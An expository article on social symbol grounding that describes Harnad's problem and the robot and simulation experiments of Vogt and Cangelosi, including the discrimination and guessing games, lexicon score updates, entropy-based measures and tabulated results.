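# Social symbol grounding in the experiments of Paul Vogt and Angelo Cangelosi

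## How words get meanings, and how two agents come to share them

Social symbol grounding is the process by which two or more agents come to share a set of words, with each agent basing the meanings on what it can itself perceive and do. A child learning to talk is an everyday example, but most experiments under this name use robots or simulated creatures, because an experimenter can start them with no words and read their memories afterwards. Paul Vogt and Angelo Cangelosi did much of this work. Vogt worked in Brussels in the late 1990s with two small mobile robots that made up names for lamps, and later with simulated populations. Cangelosi, whose group was at the University of Plymouth, bred simulated foragers that learned to tell mushrooms from toadstools, and later worked with robots that learn the names of actions.

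### The symbol grounding problem

The field takes its name from a problem posed by the psychologist Stevan Harnad. For several decades, the prevailing theory in cognitive science held that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules, much as a computer does. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) observed that such rules work only on the shapes of the symbols. People can read the symbols as standing for horses or chess moves, but then the meaning is in their heads. Harnad asked how it could belong to the system itself. He took this concern from the philosopher John Searle, who had imagined himself in a room answering Chinese messages from a rulebook without understanding a word.

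Harnad's own example is a dictionary. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary looks up one string of characters, finds another, looks that up, and never reaches anything except more characters. A person who already speaks another language might just manage it by drawing on that language and on what they know of the world, as cryptologists do with ancient scripts. A person learning Chinese as a first language would have nothing to draw on, and Harnad thought a purely symbolic model of the mind was in this position. He adds in a footnote that the entire literature of China would leave the learner just as stuck. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) presents the same argument as a difficulty for any system that has only text to go on.

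Harnad argued that the usual reply at the time, that symbols need only be connected to the world "in the right way", left nearly all of the problem unexplained. Even with a camera, something in the system has to pick out horses from everything else the camera records, and he tried to say what that would take.

Harnad began by separating discrimination from identification. To discriminate is to judge whether two inputs are the same or different, and how different. To identify is to give one response, a name, to every input in a class and to no others. A person can see that two animals differ without knowing what either of them is. Harnad thought an agent needs only *iconic representations* to discriminate. These are analogue copies of its sensory input, such as the shapes that a horse casts on the retina, and the agent can lay one over another and register the mismatch. It can't identify things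 from these copies alone, because there are too many of them and they shade into one another. It has to reduce them to the features that reliably separate horses from mules, donkeys and anything else it might confuse with a horse. Harnad called the result a *categorical representation*, and the name of such a category is an elementary symbol.

Once an agent has a few of these names, it can build others by combining them. Harnad's example is "zebra", which he defines as "horse" plus "stripes". Someone who knows this definition and can recognise horses and stripes could pick out a zebra at first sight. The new word is connected to the world through the old ones, an idea that Cangelosi later used in robots.

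Roboticists usually meet Harnad's proposal as a list of three stages, but the list is Vogt's. Vogt (2001), in *Symbol grounding in communicative mobile robots*, credits Harnad with iconisation (turning what the sensors register into an internal record), discrimination and identification. Harnad himself divided representations into iconic, categorical and symbolic. Vogt's stages are a fair working version of that division, except that they change how discrimination works. Harnad's discrimination compares raw sensory copies and needs no categories, whereas Vogt's robots discriminate by searching for a category that fits one thing and nothing else in view. Vogt thought identification was the difficult stage, because an object gives different readings from every distance and angle and the agent must still treat it as the same object.

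*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) argues that the recipe fails to solve even Harnad's own problem. The recipe also has a gap that matters more for what follows. Harnad suggested that a neural network could find the right features if it received sensory copies together with feedback about their names, but this assumes that somebody already knows the names.

### Referent, meaning and form

Vogt approached the problem by changing the definition of a symbol. Harnad's symbols are tokens that a system manipulates, so a link to the world has to be added. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had defined a sign as a relation between an object, an interpretant and a representamen. Vogt calls these the *referent*, which is the thing in the world, the *meaning*, which is the internal category through which an agent gets to the referent, and the *form*, which is the word as a signal. They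 are drawn as the corners of a triangle. A sign is a symbol when the link between form and meaning is arbitrary or conventional, so that the agent has to learn it.

*How mobile robots can self-organise a vocabulary* (Vogt 2015), the book edition of a dissertation Vogt defended in 2000, describes experiments with four lamps at different heights and robots that each carried four light sensors at the same heights. In one example, the referent was the second-lowest lamp, L1. The meaning was one robot's category for L1, which Vogt labels M-70. It consists of four numbers, one per sensor from the lowest up: 0.03, 0.99, 0.03 and 0.05. Only the second number is high, so the category fits what the robot registers when it faces L1 and hardly anything else. The form was "tyfo", a string the robots had invented.

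The robot stores the category M-70 and the word "tyfo", but the lamp stays in the arena, so part of the symbol is always outside the robot. The word is linked to the lamp only indirectly, which is why diagrams of the triangle show that side as a dotted line. The robot also used "tyfo" for another category, M-24, whose values of 0.38, 0.99, 0.03 and 0.05 fit a view of L1 in which some light also reaches the lowest sensor. The word therefore had two meanings for the same lamp. Several of Vogt's results depend on this, but an onlooker who tracked only words and lamps would have missed it.

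Vogt had put forward the Peircean definition in *The physical symbol grounding problem* (2002). He argued that if a symbol includes its referent by definition, then every symbol is already grounded and the philosophical problem disappears, leaving the engineering problem of getting an agent to construct the triangle. This mostly relocates the difficulty, and Vogt (2006) calls the remaining problem a hard one in *Language evolution and robotics*. He also concedes that "meaning" ought to cover more than a stored category, since for Peirce it depends on what the agent does with the thing and on its history with it. He still uses the word for the category when he discusses robots.

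### One agent's problem and a group's problem

The triangle does not require a second agent. A robot on its own could call M-70 "tyfo" or anything else, and its choice of label would matter only once another agent had to understand it.

In his 2006 paper *The Grounding and Sharing of Symbols*, Cangelosi gives the two problems separate names. *Physical symbol grounding* is an individual's ability to link things in the world to internal categories and those categories to symbols. *Social symbol grounding* is a group's negotiation over which words to use and which grounded meanings go with them. He finds the social process on timescales ranging from the slow emergence of language in our ancestors, through the years in which a child learns its family's language, to a single conversation in which two speakers temporarily agree on what an expression means.

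Vogt's accounts of who coined "social symbol grounding" differ slightly. *Social symbol grounding and language evolution* (2007), which he wrote with Divina, credits the term to Cangelosi's 2006 paper. In the preface to his book, written in November 2013, Vogt says that he himself has called the problem this, and cites the 2007 article. The article is the better evidence because it was written closer to the event and against Vogt's own interest. The companion term, "physical symbol grounding problem", is Vogt's. He was already using it in his dissertation, six years before Cangelosi's paper.

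A story from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine is the standard way to show that sharing meanings is harder than it looks. An anthropologist is studying a people whose language he does not know. A rabbit runs past, a native speaker exclaims "gavagai!", and the anthropologist writes down that "gavagai" means rabbit. He may well be right, but nothing he has seen or heard rules out a logically endless list of other meanings, such as dinner, running animal, undetached rabbit parts, or that it is going to rain. Philosophers call this *referential indeterminacy*. Vogt and Divina give it as the reason social grounding can be more complicated than physical grounding.

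Robots face a stark form of the anthropologist's difficulty, because one robot cannot inspect another's memory. Each builds its categories from its own sensors and its own past, so they are private and may differ considerably from another robot's. Many computer models of language evolution avoid this problem by giving every agent the same ready-made meanings, or by letting the hearer see the meaning along with the word, which makes the word unnecessary. Vogt objects to both methods.

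Quine's anthropologist is guessing at a practice that already exists, and the native speaker could in principle correct him. Two robots that start with no words face a further difficulty. Neither is a native speaker, so they have to establish the practice while they are guessing at it.

### Language games and joint attention

The experiments study shared meaning through *language games*, a term from Ludwig Wittgenstein. He held that a word gets its meaning from how people use it in some activity. Luc Steels, who ran the artificial intelligence laboratory in Brussels where Vogt did his doctorate, turned this idea into a procedure that machines could carry out. *Language Games for Autonomous Robots* (Steels, 2001) defines a language game as a sequence of verbal interactions between two agents in a specific environment.

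In Vogt's version, a game runs roughly as follows. Both robots look around, and whatever a robot detects is its *context* for that game. The speaker chooses one item from its context as the *topic*, searches for a category that fits the topic and nothing else in the context, and says its word for that category. If it has no word, it may invent one. The hearer looks up the word in its memory and works out which of the things it has detected the word could name. Both robots then adjust their memories and begin again, thousands of times over. Pairings of word and meaning that work become stronger, so the robots use them more, which strengthens them further. Vogt compares the way a shared vocabulary forms to the way an ant trail forms without anyone planning it in advance.

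However, the experimenter supplies the script, so the agents never have to discover that a signal is a name or that it is their turn to speak. They develop their own words, and Vogt's robots also develop their own categories.

Vogt argues that agents should develop words and categories together, each correcting the other, rather than form categories first and attach words to them later. His example is Tzeltal, a Mayan language whose speakers live among mountains. Where an English speaker describes things as being to the left or right, a Tzeltal speaker describes them as uphill, downhill or across. A newcomer to either community could not know which set of categories to form without hearing how people there talk. Steels had the same view. In *The role of language in learning grounded representations*, he wants each agent to acquire its own representations, but also wants these to end up similar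 enough for the agents to coordinate. He argues that language supplies the feedback that makes this possible.

A hearer can also get help from outside the language through *joint attention*, in which speaker and hearer attend to the same thing, for instance because one of them has pointed at it. The psychologist Michael Tomasello proposed it as a crucial mechanism in children's word learning, since a child who is looking where the adult is looking has far fewer candidate meanings to consider. But the anthropologist and the native speaker were both attending to the rabbit, and the meaning of "gavagai" was still in doubt. Pointing can show which object a word concerns without showing whether the word refers to the object, its colour or its movement.

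Children seem able to learn a word without sharing the speaker's attention to the object when they hear it. Vogt describes a 1994 experiment in which Tomasello and Barton taught children new words under two conditions. Some children shared the adult's attention to an object as they heard its name. Others heard the name without this cue and found out whether they had matched it correctly when the object appeared later. Both groups learned the words equally well. Vogt built the same contrast into his robots. In the *observational game*, the hearer knows the topic beforehand. In the *guessing game*, it has to infer the topic from the word and then finds out whether it was right.

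### Two research programmes

The robot work began with the conference paper *Grounding adaptive language games in robotic agents* (Steels and Vogt, 1997), on how a group of physical robots might create meaning and language by playing language games. Vogt developed the experiments in his 2000 dissertation. He later worked in a laboratory that had no robots, so he continued in simulation, which was faster and allowed larger populations. His article with Federico Divina was part of a project that aimed to simulate more than a thousand agents.

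Cangelosi began instead with foragers that had neural networks and evolved according to how well they ate. He first described them with Domenico Parisi in 1998, and Harnad co-authored some of the papers that followed. Cangelosi then moved to robots that learn names for actions and combine those names into new ones, and eventually to humanoid robots.

Vogt and Cangelosi ran separate research programmes and did no joint experiments. They cited each other, sometimes critically. In his dissertation, Vogt wrote that simulations like Cangelosi's could not solve the grounding problem even in principle, because their agents do not live in the real world, but he thought such simulations were useful for studying how grounding might work. A comparison in the dissertation is also unfavourable to Vogt's own robots, which had no task to perform with their words, whereas Cangelosi's foragers had to find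 food.

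## From light readings to categories in Vogt's two robots

Before a robot in Vogt's arena can name a lamp, it has to detect the lamp and categorize it without help from the other robot. The robots in Vogt (2015) could sense the lamps only through four light sensors, each of which measured only brightness.

### The robots and the arena

The robots were small LEGO vehicles with two motors, bumpers, a radio link, and infrared sensors for detecting each other. Their four light sensors were in a column at the front, 3.9 centimetres apart. The 2.5 by 2.5 metre arena contained four halogen lamps, each in a black cylinder that let light out through a narrow horizontal slit level with one of the sensors. The lamps are labelled L0 to L3, from lowest to highest.

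Each sensor gives a reading from 0 to 255, and Vogt calibrated the sensors so that each responded in much the same way to the lamp at its own height. Close to a lamp, the sensor level with the slit reads high and the other three usually read almost nothing. But the light spreads as it leaves the slit, and from about 60 centimetres away the neighbouring sensors start to detect it too. This spreading causes much of the trouble described below.

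In the earliest experiments the robots did all their learning on board, but their batteries lasted only about an hour and they ran out of memory. In the later ones they sent their readings by radio to a PC, which did all the later processing. Vogt also brought the robots together by hand, because they needed about a minute and a half per game to find each other. He spent eight hours over two days recording 1,000 situations, each made up of the two robots' readings from neighbouring positions. The PC then replayed these situations in random order for thousands of games, choosing the speaker and topic again each time.

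The noisy readings came from real robots in an arena, but the learning took place afterwards on a computer. Replaying the recordings let Vogt test different versions of the software on the same data. It also meant that nothing the robots learned could affect where they went or what they looked at next.

### From a rotation to a list of segments

A light sensor doesn't measure which direction the light is coming from, so the robot makes two full turns on the spot. It records only the middle 360 degrees, because starting and stopping distort the readings. The recording takes about a second and a half at 40 readings a second, which gives roughly 60 readings per sensor, with a peak wherever the robot turned past a lamp.

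The table gives the four main peaks the speaker recorded in one game. The last column gives the numbers the program derived from them by a method explained below.

| Lamp | Peak readings, lowest sensor first | Features |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 201, 9, 7, 3 | 1.00, 0.02, 0.00, 0.00 |
| L1 | 56, 59, 11, 3 | 0.94, 1.00, 0.07, 0.00 |
| L2 | 5, 41, 48, 6 | 0.00, 0.90, 1.00, 0.03 |
| L3 | 3, 3, 10, 248 | 0.00, 0.00, 0.01, 1.00 |

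The speaker was close to L0 and L3 and further from the other two. For L1, the two lowest sensors gave almost equal readings, although only one of them was level with the lamp.

To pick out the peaks, the program subtracts each sensor's noise level from its readings and sets negative results to zero. Each unbroken stretch in which at least one sensor is above zero is a *segment*, and the program treats each segment as one lamp. The segments from one rotation make up the robot's context for that game.

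This rule can produce too many segments or too few. It produced six from the speaker's record, although there were only four lamps. The extra two were small bumps just above the noise level, possibly reflections. Vogt also required each segment to contain more than one reading, which removes some of these bumps but not all.

The hearer had the opposite problem in the same game. As it turned, the light from L0 had not yet dropped to the noise level when the light from L1 arrived, so the program treated the two as a single segment and L1 was missing from the hearer's context. Vogt considered counting the tops of peaks, which would separate the two lamps, but the readings fluctuate so much that the program would often count one lamp as several. He also considered raising the noise threshold, but then the robots would miss the lamps that were further away.

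Over the whole data set, the two robots averaged 3.3 and 3.5 segments per situation. About one segment in five had no match among the other robot's segments.

### Four numbers for each lamp

Segments differ in length, so the program reduces each of them to four numbers, called *features*. For each sensor, it takes the highest reading in the segment and divides it by the highest reading that any of the four sensors reached in that segment:

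fᵢ = (maximum of sensor i in the segment) / (maximum of all four sensors in the segment)

Suppose the four maxima, after the program removes the noise, are 40, 200, 10 and 5. Dividing by 200 gives the features (0.2, 1, 0.05, 0.025). The division is meant to cancel out distance. Brightness falls roughly with the square of the distance, so a robot twice as far away might record 10, 50, 2.5 and 1.25 and get the same features. In practice the match is only approximate, because the neighbouring sensors pick up a larger share of the light as the robot moves away.

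The sensor with the strongest reading always gets a feature of 1, and this is usually the sensor level with the lamp. An onlooker could therefore identify most segments by checking which feature is 1. Vogt used this shortcut to judge whether the two robots had picked the same lamp, but he did not build it into the way they categorise. He thought a preference for the strongest sensor was simple enough to have evolved in an animal, but building it in would have gone against his aim of giving the robots as little knowledge as possible.

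Although the robots begin without any categories, Vogt had already made the lamps easier to tell apart. The matching heights and the formula ensure that, at close range, each lamp has its 1 in a different position, an advantage that a robot with a camera in an ordinary room would not have.

The division also removes the difference between a bright lamp and a faint flicker. One of the two stray bumps in the speaker's record became (0, 0, 0, 1), almost the same result as L3 gave at close range.

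### The discrimination game

The robot now has a few points, each with four coordinates, and it needs a category that fits only the one it has to name. It finds this category by playing a *discrimination game*, a procedure Steels introduced in 1996. The speaker plays the game for its chosen topic. In a guessing game, the hearer plays it for every segment that could be the topic.

A category is a region in the four-dimensional space of possible features. Each category has a *prototype*, a single point that represents it, and a segment belongs to the category whose prototype is nearest.

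The robot keeps six versions of this space, F0 to F5, at increasingly fine resolution. In F0 each dimension can hold only one value, so there is at most one prototype, which covers the whole space. In F1 each dimension can hold three values, which allows up to 3⁴ = 81 prototypes. In F2 each can hold nine, which allows up to 6,561. A segment gets one category from every version that already contains a prototype, so it can belong to as many as six categories, from general to specific.

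The robot then compares the topic's categories with those of the other segments. If C(t) is the set of categories that the topic t belongs to, and C(k) is the set for another segment k, the distinctive categories are

DC = {c in C(t) : c is not in C(k) for any other segment k in the context}

The game succeeds if this set contains at least one category. If it contains several, the robot ranks them by the average of three scores. The first reflects how often the category has been distinctive, and the second reflects how often the robot has used it in language games. The third is higher for more general categories, falling from 1 for a category in F0 to 0 for one in F5.

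If the set is empty, the robot makes new categories. It picks one of the topic's non-zero features at random and looks for the coarsest version of the space that has room for another value in that dimension. It then combines the new value with the existing coordinates in the other dimensions. Vogt chose this method because it builds up categories faster than storing the topic's four features as one new prototype. For example, when the other three dimensions of F2 are full, a single new value adds 9 × 9 × 9 = 729 prototypes.

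Suppose, for example, that the robot has only its two lowest sensors, so that L0 from the table is the point (1.00, 0.02) and L1 is (0.94, 1.00). Suppose also that it has one prototype in F0 and one in F1, and that the one in F1 is at (1.00, 0.02). The robot tries to name L1. Since each version of the space has only one prototype, both lamps belong to the same two categories. Neither category is distinctive, so the game fails.

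The robot picks one of L1's features, say the second, which has the value 1.00. F0 is full but F1 has room. The only value in the other dimension of F1 is 1.00, so the new prototype is (1.00, 1.00). The next time the robot meets these two segments, L1 is 0.06 away from the new prototype and 0.98 away from the old one, while L0 lies exactly on the old one, so the new category fits L1 and not L0.

If the robot goes on to use this category successfully in a language game, it moves the prototype c a tenth of the way towards the segment's features f:

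c′ = c + 0.10 × (f − c)

The first coordinate becomes 1.00 + 0.10 × (0.94 − 1.00) = 0.994, and the second stays at 1.00. After many successes, the prototype moves towards the middle of the views the robot has used it for.

The robot could just as easily have picked L1's first feature, which would have made the new prototype (0.94, 0.02). This also separates the two lamps, but only because the lowest sensor gave 1.00 for one and 0.94 for the other. The large difference, on the second sensor, would not have been used. The robot cannot detect that this category is worse, because both categories succeed in the current game.

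### How well the robots discriminated

The robots easily learned to tell the lamps apart. Vogt's basic experiment consisted of ten runs of 5,000 language games each. After about 500 language games, both robots succeeded in more than 90% of their discrimination games, and they averaged about 92% over the full runs.

Even this figure is too low, because Vogt counted a failure whenever a robot did not play a discrimination game. The hearer did not play one if the speaker said nothing or used a word the hearer did not know. When Vogt had the robots categorise without talking, one averaged 98.4% and the other 98.7%. A perfect score was impossible, since about one segment in 200 was identical to another in the same context.

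Vogt also tried other ways of forming categories:

- With prototypes that stayed where the robot had first put them, discrimination improved by about 1.5 percentage points. The shift is therefore not what makes the robots good at this task, although Vogt thought it might help in richer surroundings.
- With categories that could overlap at their edges, the averages fell to about 88% and 89%, because two segments were more likely to share a category.
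- With a method that repeatedly cut the space in half, the average was about 89%, mainly because the robots started slowly. Under that method a segment can fall in a part of the space that has no category yet, whereas there is always a nearest prototype.

None of these differences is large, and the task was probably too easy to show which method is best.

But the robots needed thousands of categories to do it, even though there were only four lamps. In later runs of 10,000 games with improved settings, they found more than 2,500 different categories that were distinctive in at least one game. Vogt put the total at more than 5,000, and sometimes at 10,000, when he included the categories that had failed to distinguish anything.

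### Why one lamp gets so many categories

The main reason is that a lamp gives different features from different places. A robot close to L1 gets features near (0, 1, 0, 0). The speaker in the table was further away and got (0.94, 1.00, 0.07, 0.00), which is about as close to a typical view of L0 as of L1. The prototypes M-70 and M-24, which one robot used for L1, differ in the same way but less. Changes in ambient light and battery charge add variation.

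The choice of category also depends on what else the robot has detected, because a distinctive category only has to exclude the other segments in the current context. If the robot has detected just one lamp, even the single category in F0 is distinctive, although it covers the entire space. One robot had such a category, M-19, and used it for both L0 and L2. If two lamps look alike in another context, the robot may need a much finer category for the same lamp.

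Segmentation errors can make this worse. In the game described above, the hearer recorded L2 twice, at the beginning and end of its rotation, because the lamp was straight ahead. When a context contains two segments for the same lamp, a category that fits both counts as a failure, so the robot has to find or make one that distinguishes between two views of the same lamp.

Vogt measured the result with two quantities that Edwin de Jong had developed from information theory. *Distinctiveness* is a measure of how far knowing the category m reduces uncertainty about the lamp:

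distinctiveness(m) = 1 − H(lamp | m) / H(lamp)

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and with four equally likely lamps H(lamp) is 2 bits. Suppose a robot uses a category for L0 nine times out of ten and for L1 the other time. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the category's distinctiveness is 1 − 0.47/2, or about 0.77. The robots averaged 0.96 in the basic experiment. Some categories were less distinctive, such as M-67, whose prototype (1.00, 0.99, 0.02, 0.02) fits a distant view of either L0 or L1. One robot formed it about 1,200 games into a run of 5,000 and kept using it for both lamps.

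*Parsimony* measures the reverse, how well the lamp predicts which category the robot will use. The average was 0.85, almost as high, but the uncertainty this leaves depends on the number of categories. If a robot uses 100 categories, a parsimony of 0.85 leaves about one bit of uncertainty, as much as if it tossed a coin between two categories every time it saw the lamp.

In the run that Vogt examined most closely, the robots had one clearly dominant category for each lamp and many rarer ones. The dominant categories all came from F1, so three values per sensor were generally enough to tell the four lamps apart. The robots kept adding prototypes in the finer spaces but seldom used them successfully.

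A category therefore nearly always corresponds to one lamp, but the same lamp can have several categories. This falls short of Harnad's proposal that category names should rest on features that stay the same whenever the thing appears. The discrimination game can establish that M-70 differs from everything else in one context and that M-24 differs from everything else in another, but not that the two are views of the same lamp. Categorising does not give the robots *object constancy*, the ability to recognise a thing as the same despite changes in how it appears.

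If every category had its own word, a robot could end up with hundreds of names for L1 and would switch between them as it moved around the arena. The other robot, with a different viewpoint and different categories, would be very unlikely to understand them.

Vogt concluded that discrimination games alone could not solve the grounding problem. In the same 10,000-game runs, the robots communicated successfully with only about 500 of their categories and used most of those rarely. In his 2001 paper, Vogt argues that the constancy comes from the link between categories and words, because a robot can attach one word to many categories. A year later, he reported that the robots might interpret a lamp differently on different occasions but usually called it by the same name.

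## Inventing, adopting and keeping words in the guessing game

Once a robot has found a category for its chosen lamp in the discrimination game, it needs a word for that category, and the other robot has to connect the word with the same lamp. In most of Vogt's experiments, the robots did this by playing the guessing game.

### The lexicon

Each robot has a *lexicon*, a list of entries that starts empty. Each entry pairs a form with a meaning and has an *association score*, σ, between 0 and 1, that measures how well the pair has worked for the robot so far. The forms are random consonant-vowel-consonant-vowel strings, such as "huma" or "kyga".

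The same form can appear in several entries with different meanings, and the same meaning can appear with several forms. Whether this causes trouble depends on which lamps the robot uses the words for. A word is *polysemous* here if a robot uses it for more than one lamp, and two words are *synonyms* if a robot uses both for the same lamp. "Tyfo" was not polysemous, because both its meanings, M-70 and M-24, were categories for lamp L1.

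### One game, step by step

The speaker starts with the topic's highest-ranked distinctive category. It looks for entries that have this category as their meaning, and says the form with the highest association score. If it finds no entry, it tries the next category. If it has no word for any of them, it either invents one or says nothing, which ends the game.

The hearer plays a discrimination game for every segment in its context, then looks for entries that contain the word it heard and a distinctive category of one of the segments. If it finds several, it takes the one with the highest value of

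σ + 0.1 × μ

where μ is the average score the robot uses to rank its categories. The hearer's guess is the segment that this category fits. The second term adds at most 0.1, so it matters mainly at the beginning, when all the association scores are close to zero.

Suppose a hearer has detected L0, L1 and L3, and hears "tyfo". Its lexicon pairs "tyfo" with M-70, a category for L1, at a score of 0.6, and with M-33, a category for L3, at 0.2. Both categories are distinctive, so it guesses L1, which has the higher score. If it had not detected L1, only M-33 would have applied and it would have guessed L3.

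Both robots then learn whether they had chosen the same lamp, which the software worked out by comparing their features. What they do next depends on how the game went:

| Outcome | Speaker | Hearer |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker has no word | May invent a word, with a starting score of 0.01 | Does nothing |
| Hearer has no entry that fits | Changes nothing | Adopts the word for a segment it picks at random, with a starting score of 0.01 |
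| Mismatch: they chose different lamps | Lowers the score of the entry it used | Lowers the score of the entry it used; in later versions, also adopts the word for another segment |
| Success: they chose the same lamp | Raises the score of the entry it used and lowers its competitors | Does the same |

When the hearer adopts a word, it guesses which lamp the word refers to. With three or four segments in view, the guess is usually wrong. The wrong pairing starts with a very low score, though, and that score drops further whenever the pairing leads to a mismatch.

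A word can also acquire additional meanings through adoption. A hearer may know a word but have no entry for it that fits the current scene. For example, it may have learned "tyfo" for M-70 while standing close to L1. From further away, L1 falls under M-24, so M-70 doesn't fit anything the robot has detected. The speaker, meanwhile, may be standing where it stood in an earlier game and using the same word as before. The hearer treats "tyfo" as a new word and attaches it to a random segment. If that segment is L1, "tyfo" now covers both views of the lamp.

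### How the scores change

After a success, each robot changes the score of the entry it used:

σ → ησ + (1 − η)

It also lowers the score of every competitor, meaning every other entry with the same form or the same meaning:

σ → ησ

The scores of entries that share neither the form nor the meaning do not change. After a mismatch, each robot multiplies the score of the entry it used by η and does not change the scores of competing entries.

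With η = 0.9, a successful entry at 0.5 rises to 0.55, and a competitor at 0.4 falls to 0.36. One game nearly doubles the gap between them, from 0.10 to 0.19. The robot is then more likely to choose the successful entry again, which gives that entry more chances to succeed.

Vogt calls η the learning rate, which is misleading because a higher η makes the scores change more slowly, and at η = 1 they would never change. A new word's score starts at 0.01 and takes 7 consecutive successes to pass 0.5 when η is 0.9, but 68 when η is 0.99.

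Lowering competitors' scores is called *lateral inhibition*. In the basic experiment described below, one robot at first used "kyga" as its main word for both M-5, a category for L2, and M-61, a category for L3. After about 1,750 games, "lyzu" began to replace "kyga" for M-61, and the robot kept "kyga" for M-5. Each success with "lyzu" for M-61 or "kyga" for M-5 lowered the score of "kyga" for M-61.

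However, lateral inhibition weakens useful competitors as well as harmful ones. When "tyfo" succeeds with M-70, the robot lowers the score of "tyfo" with M-24, although that pairing is also correct. The damage is limited because M-70 and M-24 belong to the same version of the feature space, where each view of a lamp has only one category. When the robot sees L1 as M-24, the pairing with M-70 does not apply, so the robot will still say "tyfo" as long as no other word has a higher score for M-24.

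### How Vogt measured success

*Communicative success* is the share of the last 100 games that the robots counted as successful. *Actual success* is the share of those games in which an outside observer would judge that both robots chose the same lamp. The two are equal in the guessing game because Vogt used the same test for the robots' feedback and for the observer.

Neither could reach 100%, because the hearer had not always detected the speaker's topic. To find the maximum, Vogt counted how many of one robot's segments in each recorded situation had a counterpart among the other's. The average share is the *potential understandability*. In the first recording it was 81% for one robot's segments and 78% for the other's, so the maximum was about 80%.

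The robots also received misleading feedback when a lamp went undetected. If the hearer has not detected L1, it cannot guess correctly when the speaker uses the word for L1. When it guesses another lamp, both robots lower the scores of the entries they used, even if those entries were correct.

Vogt gives two figures for the robots' chance success rate. In his book he puts it at about 29%, roughly one divided by the average number of segments in view. In the 2001 paper he gives 23.5%, along with a ceiling of 79.5%. The lower figure probably allows for topics that the hearer has not detected, since the book's method gives 29.6% for the recording used in his best experiments, and 79.5% of that is 23.5%. The 2001 figure is therefore the better baseline, and the basic experiment is further above chance than the book suggests.

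Success rates do not reveal what each robot uses a word for. For that Vogt used two more of de Jong's entropy measures. *Specificity* has the same form as distinctiveness, with a word w in place of a category:

specificity(w) = 1 − H(lamp | w) / H(lamp)

The calculation is also the same, so a word that a robot uses for one of the four lamps 90% of the time and for another 10% of the time has a specificity of about 0.77. A word that it uses for only one lamp scores 1, and a word that it uses equally often for all four scores 0.

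*Consistency* is the reverse measure, and shows how far the lamp determines the word:

consistency(lamp) = 1 − H(word | lamp) / H(word)

Here H(word) is the logarithm of the number of words, so the result depends on the size of the lexicon. Suppose a robot calls L1 "tyfo" nine times out of ten and uses one other word the rest of the time. L1 has a consistency of 0.84 if the lexicon has 8 words, but 0.88 if it has 16. The robot's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the measure is a poor guide to synonymy when lexicons grow.

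To get a score for a whole lexicon, Vogt weighted each word or lamp by how often it occurred. The formula printed in his book also divides the weighted sum by the number of words or lamps. This must be a slip, because with 8 words it would limit specificity to 0.125, and he reports values above 0.6. Those values make sense only as ordinary weighted averages.

Vogt calculated both measures separately for each robot, so neither measure can show that the robots agree. If one robot used "huma" only for L0 and the other used it only for L3, both would have a specificity of 1 for that word, but they would misunderstand each other whenever they used it.

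### The basic experiment

Vogt began with settings from earlier trials. In the basic experiment, η was 0.99, and a speaker without a word invented one with a probability of 0.02. He ran the experiment ten times, with 5,000 games in each run, all using the 1,000 or so recorded situations.

Communicative success averaged 35.1%, including the early games, when the robots had hardly any words. Success reached about 20% after 500 games and about 45% by the end of the runs. When Vogt extended the runs to 10,000 games, it levelled off at a little over 50%, well below the ceiling of 80%.

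Specificity and consistency were both much higher, at about 0.82 and 0.81. By the end, the robots were using 8 words successfully, with about 100 meanings between them. In the run Vogt examined, the robots at first used "huma" for all four lamps, but after about 1,000 games they used it mainly for L0. They never agreed on "wosa" and "vyqa", which each robot used for a different lamp. Vogt attributed many of the failures to polysemy and synonymy.

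Vogt tested the robots on the same situations they had learned from, so they may have succeeded by memorising them. Each situation can supply about seven games, since either robot can be the speaker and any of its segments can be the topic. That makes about 7,000 possible games, so many will be repeated in a run of 10,000. If the robots were memorising situations, they should do better with fewer to memorise. Vogt repeated the basic experiment with only 606 situations, and average success was 0.354, almost the same as before. This makes memorisation an unlikely explanation, though it doesn't replace a test on new recordings.

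### Which changes helped

Vogt then varied the settings one at a time, again in runs of 5,000 games.

Every value of η that Vogt tried from 0.1 to 0.9 updated the scores faster than 0.99 and gave higher success. With 0.99, the robots learned too slowly. They stopped improving after about 500 games with η = 1, which keeps the scores fixed, and with η = 0, which erases an entry's history after a single game. Values from 0.2 to 0.9 all worked about equally well. Vogt could not explain this, since a robot with η = 0.2 relies almost entirely on its last few games.

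When Vogt raised the probability of inventing a word to 0.1 or more, success rose by 5 to 9 percentage points and specificity by about 0.09. At the original setting, a speaker without a word for a category stayed silent 49 times out of 50. The category then had no word until the robot, as hearer, attached an existing one to it, often wrongly. With more new words, each word had fewer meanings and was more likely to keep referring to one lamp. But the robots also ended up with far more words than they needed. The number they used successfully rose from 8 to 25 when the probability was 0.1, and to more than 80 when they always invented a word.

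In the basic experiment, the hearer adopted a word only if it had no entry that fitted. A hearer that had attached a word to the wrong lamp could therefore keep making the same mistake. Vogt changed the rule so that, after a mismatch, the hearer also attached the word to another segment. Average success rose to 0.416, but specificity fell to about 0.71 because existing words picked up more meanings, many of them wrong.

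Vogt also tried telling the hearer which segment was correct. Average success was 0.415 when he did this after mismatches and 0.398 when he did it at every adoption, and neither differs significantly from the result with random choice. So few segments are in view that a hearer guessing at random has only two or three to choose from after eliminating one wrong answer, and repeated games can correct a bad guess. Vogt warned that random guessing might fail in a more complex environment.

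Other changes made less difference. Success stayed near 0.35 when prototypes did not move or when categories overlapped. It fell to 0.264 with the method that repeatedly halved the feature space, mainly because success almost stopped rising after the first 1,000 games.

Vogt also tested lateral inhibition by removing it, but only in the observational game, in which the hearer knows the topic beforehand. Average specificity fell from about 0.69 to 0.62. This is weak evidence on its own, because specificity varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Vogt relied on this result partly because Steels, de Jong and others had also found lateral inhibition essential.

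### The tuned experiment

For the tuned experiment, Vogt combined the changes that had helped. He set η to 0.9, let hearers adopt words after a mismatch, and tried two probabilities of invention, 0.1 and 0.4. He also used a recording made after he replaced the robots' worn gears, although it had not given significantly better results on its own. He did ten runs of 10,000 games for each probability.

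| | Basic | Tuned, invention 0.1 | Tuned, invention 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games per run | 5,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Average success | 0.351 | 0.624 | 0.628 |
| Specificity | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Consistency | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Words in successful use at the end | 8 | 16 | 34 |

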